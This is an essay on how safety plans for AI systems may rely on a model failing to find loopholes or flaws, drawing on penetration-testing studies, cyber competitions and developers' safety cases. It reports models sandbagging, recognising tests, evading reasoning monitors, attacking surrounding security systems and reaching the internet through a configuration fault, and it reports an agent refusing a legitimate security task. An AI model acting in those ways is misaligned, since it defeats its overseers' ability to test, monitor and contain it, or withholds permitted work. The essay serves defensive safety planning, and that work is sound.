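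Training can raise a model's pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) while lowering its pass@100 (the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds). Suppose an untrained model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@100 has fallen from about 93% to 50%.

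Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything that the trained model could.

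A model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's lead on that set. The researchers also report that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

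By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k. So a model can acquire new strategies, and the limit that Yue and colleagues describe applies when a model learns from its own attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this limit, arguing that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of solving a hard problem, but training on easier problems raises this to one in a thousand. The model will then solve the hard problem during training, although no realistic number of attempts would have produced a solution at the start.

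Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so they use values up to about 1,000. A strategy that a model uses once in 1,000 attempts before training counts as old by this standard, but a company that uses the model will notice a very large change if training raises the frequency to nine in ten. Yue and colleagues don't claim that the limit is permanent. They point out that programs trained by reinforcement learning have found new strategies in games such as Go, and they suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might help language models do the same. Their experiments covered problems that a model answers in one go, while the agents in METR's tests could read files, run programs and react to what they found.

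If the limit does hold for the complaints system, the engineer could look for loopholes before training starts by sampling the base model 1,000 times on each task and examining the attempts that score suspiciously well. A trick with a probability of one in a thousand would turn up in about 63% of such searches. But 100,000 training attempts would be just as likely to find a trick that is a hundred times rarer, which the engineer's search would miss 99% of the time.

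Their results also complicate the prediction that more capable models find more loopholes. If training narrows what a model tries, the trained model may score much higher than the base model but never produce a trick that the base model occasionally finds. The engineer couldn't count on this, because nobody knows in advance which tricks training will remove, and training reinforces any trick that raises the score.

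## How much of what human experts find do AI systems find?

Experiments on reward hacking show which loopholes models use, but they rarely come with a long list of loopholes that people found separately. Security testing does. When a professional reports a flaw in some software, other people can check whether an AI system found the same flaw. A searcher's coverage is the share of a known set of strategies that it finds. If H is the set that people know about and A is the set that the AI finds, then

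coverage = (number of strategies in both A and H) / (number of strategies in H).

An AI that found every strategy humans can find would have 100% coverage of any list of human findings. An AI with zero coverage can still be dangerous, since it may find a worse flaw that nobody had noticed. Only valid findings should count, because a system that called every line of code a flaw would otherwise have full coverage despite being useless.

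### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The share of human experts' findings that an AI also finds is hard to interpret without knowing how often people find the same things as each other. In 2017, two studies measured how often separate parties find the same software flaw. The question drew interest partly because governments keep some flaws secret to use for spying and wanted to know how long such secrets last.

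In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in four software projects. More than one party had independently reported 340 of them (12.7%).

| Software | Serious flaws | Share that a second party also reported | Share of those that a third party reported too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | About 20% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | About 30% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | About 30% |
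| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | – |

In Chrome, a flaw that two parties had found was about twice as likely to be found again as a flaw that only one had found. Firefox and Android show the same pattern. Herr and colleagues suggest that flaws people find repeatedly are easier to find. So if three engineers have separately noticed the dead-address loophole, the next searcher is more likely to notice it than a loophole that only one engineer noticed. Severe flaws may be harder to find than minor ones. Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to report flaws, told the researchers that it received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of flaws in the next most severe class.

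In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found much less overlap. They examined records of about 200 flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and could use to break into computers. Outsiders discovered and published 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

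Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties that reported the same flaw to its maker, while Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret stock with what the public later learned. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws from the people who publish their finds, and look in different ways. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those found by reading code. The length of the period matters too, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the figures differ even over three months. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the flaws in Chrome and 20.2% of those in Android, compared with Ablon and Bogart's figure of under 1%.

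Both studies probably underestimate how often people find the same thing. Once a company publishes a repair, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so for some projects a duplicate has as little as a week to appear. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only one team, so the table doesn't count Heartbleed as a duplicate. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that the RAND figures include only flaws that became public, whereas critics of secret stocks worry about flaws that other governments and criminals find and keep secret.

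These rates describe what everybody else combined found and reported. One searcher working alone would have found less, so an AI that misses most of what an expert found may be doing no worse than another expert would.

### Ten professionals and an agent on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to look for flaws in a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each spent about ten hours searching. Together they found 49 different flaws, and their individual totals ranged from 3 to 13.

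Those totals add up to 69, so the average tester found about 14% of the 49 flaws and the most productive testers found 27%. Even these figures are too high, because the list includes each tester's own finds. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two testers. An eleventh tester would probably have added to the list. Some of this variety must come from the size of the network, since nobody can examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours.

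The researchers also built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one model plans the work and hands out tasks to others. The better of its two versions used a mixture of models from 2025. It made 11 reports in its first ten hours, and 9 were valid. On a score that rewarded difficult and serious finds, it beat nine of the ten professionals. But it can't have found more than 9 of the 49 items on their list, or 18%. The share was probably lower, because ARTEMIS also broke into a server that none of the professionals got into.

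So an agent can outscore nearly every expert in a test and still miss more than four fifths of what those experts found as a group. The assumption covers everything the group found, including what only one person noticed.

How much this should reassure a defender depends on what the agent is used for. The scoring gave 8 points for a critical flaw and at most 5 for any other. ARTEMIS earned 54 points for severity from nine flaws. Nine non-critical flaws could have earned at most 45, so at least three of its finds were critical, and an intruder may need only one. If the university had relied on ARTEMIS to decide what to repair, it would have left open at least 40 flaws that people had found.

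The software around a model also affects how much it finds. GPT-5 did better than half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it stopped after less than 20 minutes and beat only two of them. In a third system, CyAgent, it beat none. Claude Code and another agent refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. Someone who tested only those two agents might have concluded that the models couldn't find flaws.

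### Why did the agent miss what people found?

Eight of the ten professionals found a remote console that let them control several Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed it in the main test. Using the console required looking at a screen and clicking, which ARTEMIS did badly because it worked through text commands. It looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor faults in the console's settings and moved on.

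Working in text helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in the web page that controls one kind of server. An older server on the network had the same flaw, but modern browsers won't load its page because its encryption is outdated, and no professional got past this. ARTEMIS didn't need a browser and broke in. If each professional had independently had a 60% chance of finding the flaw on the older server, the chance of all ten missing it would have been 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. Their misses were evidently not independent, because their browsers all failed in the same way.

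These two cases weaken the inference from "people find this easily" to "an AI will find it". If people find a flaw easily, that is some evidence that a machine will too, but the console was among the easiest flaws for people to find, and ARTEMIS missed it because it lacked a tool. Giving the agent a better tool can fix such a miss, and Lin and colleagues expect agents that can operate a graphical screen to overcome many of these limits.

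The best professionals tended to use one flaw to look for deeper ones, while ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and started on something else. But it could run up to eight searches at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals. It once reported logging in with a default password because the server had returned a success response. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

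### Failing to find a route and failing to follow it

An AI may miss a flaw because it never thinks to look in the right place, or because it looks there but can't do what is needed. It may miss an escape route from a box for the same reasons.

Lin and colleagues tried to determine whether ARTEMIS had missed four flaws that professionals had found because it failed to recognise them or because it couldn't exploit them. They reran the weaker version of ARTEMIS with five levels of hints, from detailed guidance down to only the name of the machine, and allowed up to two hours at each level. It found all four flaws at least once. With the vaguest hints, it often reported other, less serious problems on the same machine and then moved on. The researchers conclude that the agent mostly failed to recognise where the flaws were, and could exploit them once it had located them.

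The evidence is thin, covering only four flaws with one run at each level, and hints can help an agent carry out an attack as well as find it. But if the conclusion is right, these misses would offer little protection against an agent that had read a description of the flaw, such as an engineer's bug report.

On long tasks, an agent can know every step and still fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has a simulated network attack with 32 steps, and its designers know the solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

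A single finished attempt shows that the model was able to find everything it needed for at least one complete route, so April's 30% completion rate measures its reliability rather than its coverage. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, finishing 30% of the time would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. The model could therefore double its completion rate by cutting its failures from about 3.7% of steps to 1.6%, without learning any new kind of attack. With only ten attempts in each month, chance may also explain much of the increase.

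The two kinds of failure have different consequences for a defender. An agent that reliably overlooks one step will fail however often it tries, unless it finds a way around that step. But if an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, provided the attempts are independent and nobody stops it early.

### Flaws that people planted

Nobody knows how many flaws a real network has, but competition organisers can plant flaws and measure what share of them a system finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the August 2025 final, reports that seven teams' systems worked on 53 projects for around 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on using language models.

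DARPA reports that the systems identified 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. That matches the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, which is 54 planted flaws found in 63 challenges. But in a podcast about the competition, DARPA put the number of planted flaws at 70, which would make the share found 77%.

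| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 or 70 |
| Found | 22 | 54 |
| Coverage | 37% | 86% or 77% |
| Repaired | 15 | 43 |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The semifinal counts come from *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The last row separates finding a flaw from dealing with it. The systems improved at both, but they improved more at finding flaws.

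These percentages describe what all the teams found between them, and any one system may have found much less. They are therefore comparable to the ten professionals' pooled list, not to one professional's share of it. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers make by accident. But a person deliberately wrote each one, so they are a good example of strategies that humans can identify. Together, the seven systems still missed between 9 and 16 of them in nearly six days.

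The systems had limited time, and the seven teams together could spend at most $945,000. That is too little to show what a government or a large company could find. The results also don't show whether the systems would have found the remaining flaws with ten times as much money, or only the same 54 more quickly.

### Flaws that people had missed

The systems in the final also found 18 flaws in widely used software that nobody had planted. DARPA describes these as zero-days, meaning flaws for which no repair is publicly available. Every team's system found at least one of them, and the systems produced repairs for 11.

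People may already have found some of the 18 flaws and kept them in a private collection like RAND's. More than half of the flaws in RAND's collection were still unknown to the public when the study ended, and exploits in it lasted 6.9 years on average. But the programmers who maintained the software had evidently missed all 18, as had anyone else who would have reported them.

Similarly, ARTEMIS broke into a server after all ten professionals had failed. A system may miss much of what humans find because it searches badly or because it searches in different places.

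A low rediscovery rate among people is also weaker evidence that a finding will stay secret once searching becomes cheap. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, or $291 for a full 16-hour run. The $2,000 paid to each professional would have covered six such runs. How much those runs would find in total depends on how much their findings overlap.

### Do many copies miss the same things?

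Suppose that two searchers each miss a share m of the flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss m² of them. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If m is 40%, two independent searchers would together miss 16% of the flaws. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 28%, and with a correlation of 1 the second searcher would add nothing. Many copies of one model could therefore find hardly more flaws than one copy, just as extra search barely helped the Go program that kept falling for the same trap.

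*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, even when the models come from different companies. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The answers reportedly formed two main groups, one in which time was a river and one in which it was a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. The answers were again concentrated, with 80.5% comparing time to a river. But the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, and there were 35 other comparisons, most of them rare. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

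Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. It treated two answers as alike if their similarity score was above 0.8, and compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even though the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, so the experiments can't show that models are more alike than humans are.

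Of the 37 comparisons in the new experiment, 26 appeared only when a model listed several metaphors rather than offering one. An engineer who asks 100 copies of a model for the best way to cheat the complaints score may get much the same trick from most of them, and could learn more by asking each copy for twenty different tricks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

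Metaphors are only indirect evidence about security. A model writing a metaphor gets no feedback, while an agent testing a network sees how each machine responds, and small early differences can lead two copies to different parts of the network. Shared tools are a more direct reason to expect copies to miss the same things. If ARTEMIS can't operate a graphical interface, a thousand copies of it can't either. The ten professionals were similarly limited by their browsers, so a mixed team of people and agents may find more than a larger team of either.

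### How quickly do the misses disappear?

The competition gives the clearest measure of change, although its two rounds used different flaws. The share of flaws found rose from 37% to at least 77% in a year, so the share missed fell from 63% to 23%, or to 14% on the higher estimate. If the two rounds were equally difficult and the later systems still found everything the earlier ones had, the later systems would have found between 64% and 77% of what the earlier ones missed. In that case, a defender who assumed in 2024 that AI systems would keep missing a flaw because they had all missed it so far would probably have been wrong by 2025.

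The same calculation would be less reliable for the next year. The flaws that remain after each improvement are likely to be the hardest ones, which could slow progress. Some may depend on a single missing ability, as the remote console did, and AI systems could start finding many of those at once when developers add that ability. A defender can't tell from an average rate of improvement which case applies to the flaw they are worried about.

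## When may a safety plan rely on an AI failing to find something?

Developers release models partly because tests show that the models can't do certain harmful things, even though AI systems may soon find a flaw that all of them have missed so far. Whether relying on these tests breaks the planning rule depends on what the developer claims.

Suppose the company now scores its complaints system by phone survey, and an outside firm stores the results. The engineer realises that the AI could raise its score by breaking into the firm's computers. Someone who says this won't happen may mean that the AI hasn't noticed the possibility, that it lacks the skill to break in, or that nothing it can reach is connected to those computers.

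Under the assumption, a safety plan can't rely on the AI not noticing a route. It can rely on the AI lacking the skill to use the route, for as long as tests support that claim. Closing the route is better, because that works however skilled the AI becomes. For the escape routes from a box, not noticing a route would mean that f, the chance of finding it, is low. A lack of skill or a closed route would mean that w, the chance that the route works, is low.

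A year without a break-in fits all three claims equally well. To tell ignorance from lack of skill, the engineer can put a copy of the AI in a safe imitation of the firm's network, tell it the route, and ask it to break in. If the copy succeeds, the company can't claim the AI lacks the skill.

### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it. Industries that build dangerous machinery have long used them. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which holds that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early and detailed account of such arguments. They list six premises:

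1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has listed strategies by which the AI or its users could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that the AI could do if it were able to carry out those strategies.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
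5. The AI will keep failing throughout the period of use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking of strategies, compared with the users and the AI.

The third premise makes the argument largely compatible with the assumption. The testers give the AI the idea and show it how to proceed, so they aren't relying on it to overlook a strategy they know about. The sixth premise is harder to defend, since red teams inevitably miss some strategies. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which means showing that the AI also fails much easier versions of the tasks. The AI would then become dangerous only if a strategy the red team missed helped it a great deal.

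The method works less well when the harmful ability is finding things. A tester can show a model how to exploit a known software flaw, but can only train it to find unknown flaws by showing it how people found earlier ones. If the model then finds nothing, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or was unlucky. Developers' strictest thresholds for weapons and hacking concern such abilities.

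Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could be strong but would weaken as AIs became more capable, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They expected developers to rely next on measures that restrict the AI, then on evidence that it behaves well despite being able to cause harm, and eventually on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecast that inability arguments would dominate early safety cases but not later ones.

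By 2026 developers were combining these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues partly from inability, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI has given outside assessors similar claims to check. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. One, Apollo Research, will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI isn't claiming here that its models are unable to subvert their developers' intentions,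 although the claim about their reasoning does depend on their being unable to hide it.

### Deciding when the tests are unclear

OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds in advance for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Decisions are difficult when tests don't establish whether a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

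On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could no longer argue convincingly that Astra lacked these capabilities, though it hadn't established that Astra had them. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent.

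OpenAI had stronger evidence by 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions with experts, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

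If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, the older controls would have stayed in place for another 25 days. The precaution was worthwhile in this case, but one success doesn't show how often such precautions would be unnecessary.

OpenAI therefore couldn't base its case for releasing Astra on inability. It relied instead on safeguards against misuse, monitoring, and evidence that Astra respects restrictions. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's preferences, but a model that recognised the trap would behave the same way.

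When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) treated the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not CB-2. A model at CB-1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones.

The first of these decisions resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether any of its models meets CB-1. The company treats Opus 5.5 as if it meets CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that were treated this way as a precaution (Anthropic, 2026).

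Anthropic accepted an inability argument for CB-2. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human experts.

Some of these weaknesses are safer to rely on than others. An expert user could correct the errors and supply the ideas, so the finding mostly concerns people who would need the model to do an expert's job. The reliance on abstracts might disappear if someone made the model read full papers. A lack of new ideas looks harder to fix from outside, but it is also a failure to find things, which is the kind of inability that is hardest to establish by testing. Anthropic didn't rely on inability alone, and also restricted access to biology research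 abilities that could be used for harm as well as good.

### When a failed test proves little

Testers often have much less time with a model than its users will. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had ten business days of access and used five tasks to assess whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research, and it calls the evaluation preliminary. Even a developer with unlimited access may fail to draw out its own model's full ability. Anthropic admits in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that this happened in one test, which measured how well the model times harmful actions. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company should proceed as if future models could time such actions well.

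A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still succeed fairly often. If it fails ten independent attempts, its success rate could be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A thousand failures would lower that limit to about 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts after release would produce about 3,000 successes.

Angell and colleagues asked models the same harmful questions 10,000 times and found that larger budgets had an effect, though its size varied widely between models. Companies also sell versions of a model that do more computation on each task. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and that OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered.

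How much extra tries reduce a margin of safety depends on why the model failed. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test that Anthropic built from engineering problems its staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85%. If Opus 5.5 had a 55.8% chance of solving each problem, it would solve 1 − 0.442³, or about 91%, of them at least once in three independent tries. But if it always solved the same 55.8% of the problems and never solved the others, extra tries would add nothing. The true effect is probably between these two, so a developer who relies on such a margin should report how it changes with the number of tries. The developer would also have to adjust the 85% mark, since Anthropic presumably didn't set it for a model with three tries and someone to pick the correct answer.

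New tools can remove a margin without any change to the model. GPT-5, for example, was a much better hacker with the *ARTEMIS* software than in Codex. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made a program 427 times faster when tested with an experimental set of supporting software. The threshold for that task was a 100-fold speedup. According to the post, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model was below its autonomy threshold.

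The problem gets worse if a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One check is to train the model further on correct demonstrations, since it may then start to use an ability it was hiding. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced AI might resist this training. They also consider a failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability than a failure after training on demonstrations, because reinforcement learning can't reward something the model never tries.

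To look for sandbagging by Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts. If 0.3% of all the transcripts had contained visible sandbagging, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including a case. But a model that underperformed without mentioning it could pass this check every time, because the check only detects visible sandbagging.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its argument that this may be more common than the company believes. In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress if it happens too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also described safety cases in the guidelines as something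 to build towards, and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Finally, the tests may not include a situation that would reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

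### Sorting the claims in a safety plan

Suppose the company wants to replace its complaints system with a more capable model. The AI will run on an isolated computer, and a program will collect its replies from that computer and post them. The survey firm phones a random sample of customers and skips anyone whose phone number is missing. The engineer's safety plan contains five claims.

| Claim | Does it need the AI to miss something? | Repair | When the claim expires |
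|---|---|---|---|
| A. The AI won't realise that it could delete unhappy customers' phone numbers | Yes | Withdraw the permission to edit numbers, and count missing numbers as unhappy customers | At once: the company drops it |
| B. The AI can't break into the survey firm's computers | No, if it fails even when testers show it the route | Test it with the best tools and largest budget it will have, and on easier versions | After six months, or sooner if the model, tools or budget change |
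| C. The AI has no connection to the internet | No, if the connection is really closed | Remove the network hardware, and have people and AI systems try to get out | No fixed date, but the company retests after every change |
| D. A monitor that reads the AI's reasoning will catch it cheating | Yes, unless the AI is unable to plan without writing its plans down | Test the monitor with the reasoning hidden, and add checks on what the AI does | After three months, or with any new model |
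| E. The AI was honest in 1,000 trial cases, so it will be honest in use | Yes, if it was honest only because it recognised the trials, or because it hadn't yet found a way to cheat | Audit real cases without warning, and remove what it gains by cheating | With any new model or new task |

Claim E is risky because the AI may have recognised the trials and behaved well for that reason. The company would then be relying on the AI to mistake real work for a trial, which means missing every difference that an engineer could point out.

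Claim D looks strong in published tests, but the protection depends heavily on the monitor being able to read the model's reasoning. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 hidden harmful tasks to carry out alongside its assigned work, and a monitor that could read its reasoning almost always caught it. When the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 49% of attempts on one test, compared with 6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The company can keep the monitor, but it shouldn't assume that an AI that wanted to cheat would keep describing its plans in its reasoning.

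Claim C also needs evidence, because people can be wrong about which routes are closed. OpenAI tightened its isolation after the July break-ins, but on 20 September a model in training used a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now cuts its training clusters off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to get out. Using these teams is a sensible way to test claim C, since the searchers improve along with the models they are testing.

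Claim B matters only if claim C fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has left a connection open, and tests suggest that an AI with a connection would have at most a 5% chance of breaking into the survey firm. The risk of a break-in is then at most 0.05%. If the company installs a new model without repeating the tests, it no longer has any basis for the 5% figure. Under the assumption, it should plan on a risk of 1%, twenty times as high.

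The company can use its margin of safety to choose an expiry date for claim B. Suppose that breaking in would take a skilled person T = 16 hours, and that the AI completes half of comparable tasks that take such a person h = 2 hours. If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every D = 4 months, they will reach 16 hours after

D × log₂(T / h) = 4 × log₂ 8 = 12 months.

A six-month limit leaves room for error, which is needed because even an AI that fails most 16-hour tasks may complete a few, and because progress may be faster than expected. An unchanged model won't improve at this rate, but the software around it might, and the company may replace the model.

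Such dates have some precedent. OpenAI has committed, under European rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

A date or a single measure of ability isn't enough, though. OpenAI later proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the company tied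 claim B to perplexity alone, a new tool could make the AI a much better hacker without triggering a new test.

### The cost of assuming the worst everywhere

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5 because it judged them much less able to help develop new weapons. A planner who never accepted a claim of inability would have to treat every model as if it could do everything that human experts can. Researchers would then lose access to useful biology even in small, cheap models that add little danger.

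OpenAI's response to Astra illustrates some of the other drawbacks of caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* warns users that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Excessive caution can make some harms more likely, because defenders who can't use a model to find flaws may leave flaws unfixed that an attacker then finds by other means.

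These drawbacks are a reason to apply the strictest version of the rule only when the harm would be severe and the repair is easy, as in the earlier threshold calculation. They are a weaker reason to accept claim A, because the company loses very little by withdrawing a permission.

### Can any test count against the assumption?

Critics can object that the assumption is impossible to refute, because when a model doesn't find a loophole, supporters of the assumption can say that the model wasn't capable enough, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model was hiding its ability. *Thezvi* comes close to this when he says he would be very sceptical of a model's failure on tests of covert sabotage, because the model has an incentive to fail.

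There is something to his worry, but a failed test can't be evidence for an ability if a passed test would be too. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into the survey firm. A model without the ability always fails the test, while a model with it fails 30% of the time, because of sandbagging or poor testing. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

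(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 23%.

If able models always hid the ability, a failure would leave the probability that the model was dangerous at 50%. The test would be worthless, but it wouldn't make the engineer more confident of danger. Better tests lower the 30% chance that an able model fails. If extra training and stronger tools cut that chance to 5%, a failure would reduce the probability of danger to about 5%.

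When the assumption is used as a planning rule, it isn't meant to be true or false, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to planners who won't say what evidence would let them depart from the rule. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. For claim B, the engineer could write down before testing which tasks the AI must fail, what help it will get and how many attempts it will have. A critic who thought the model was sandbagging would then have to say which of those conditions was too weak and what result would change their mind.
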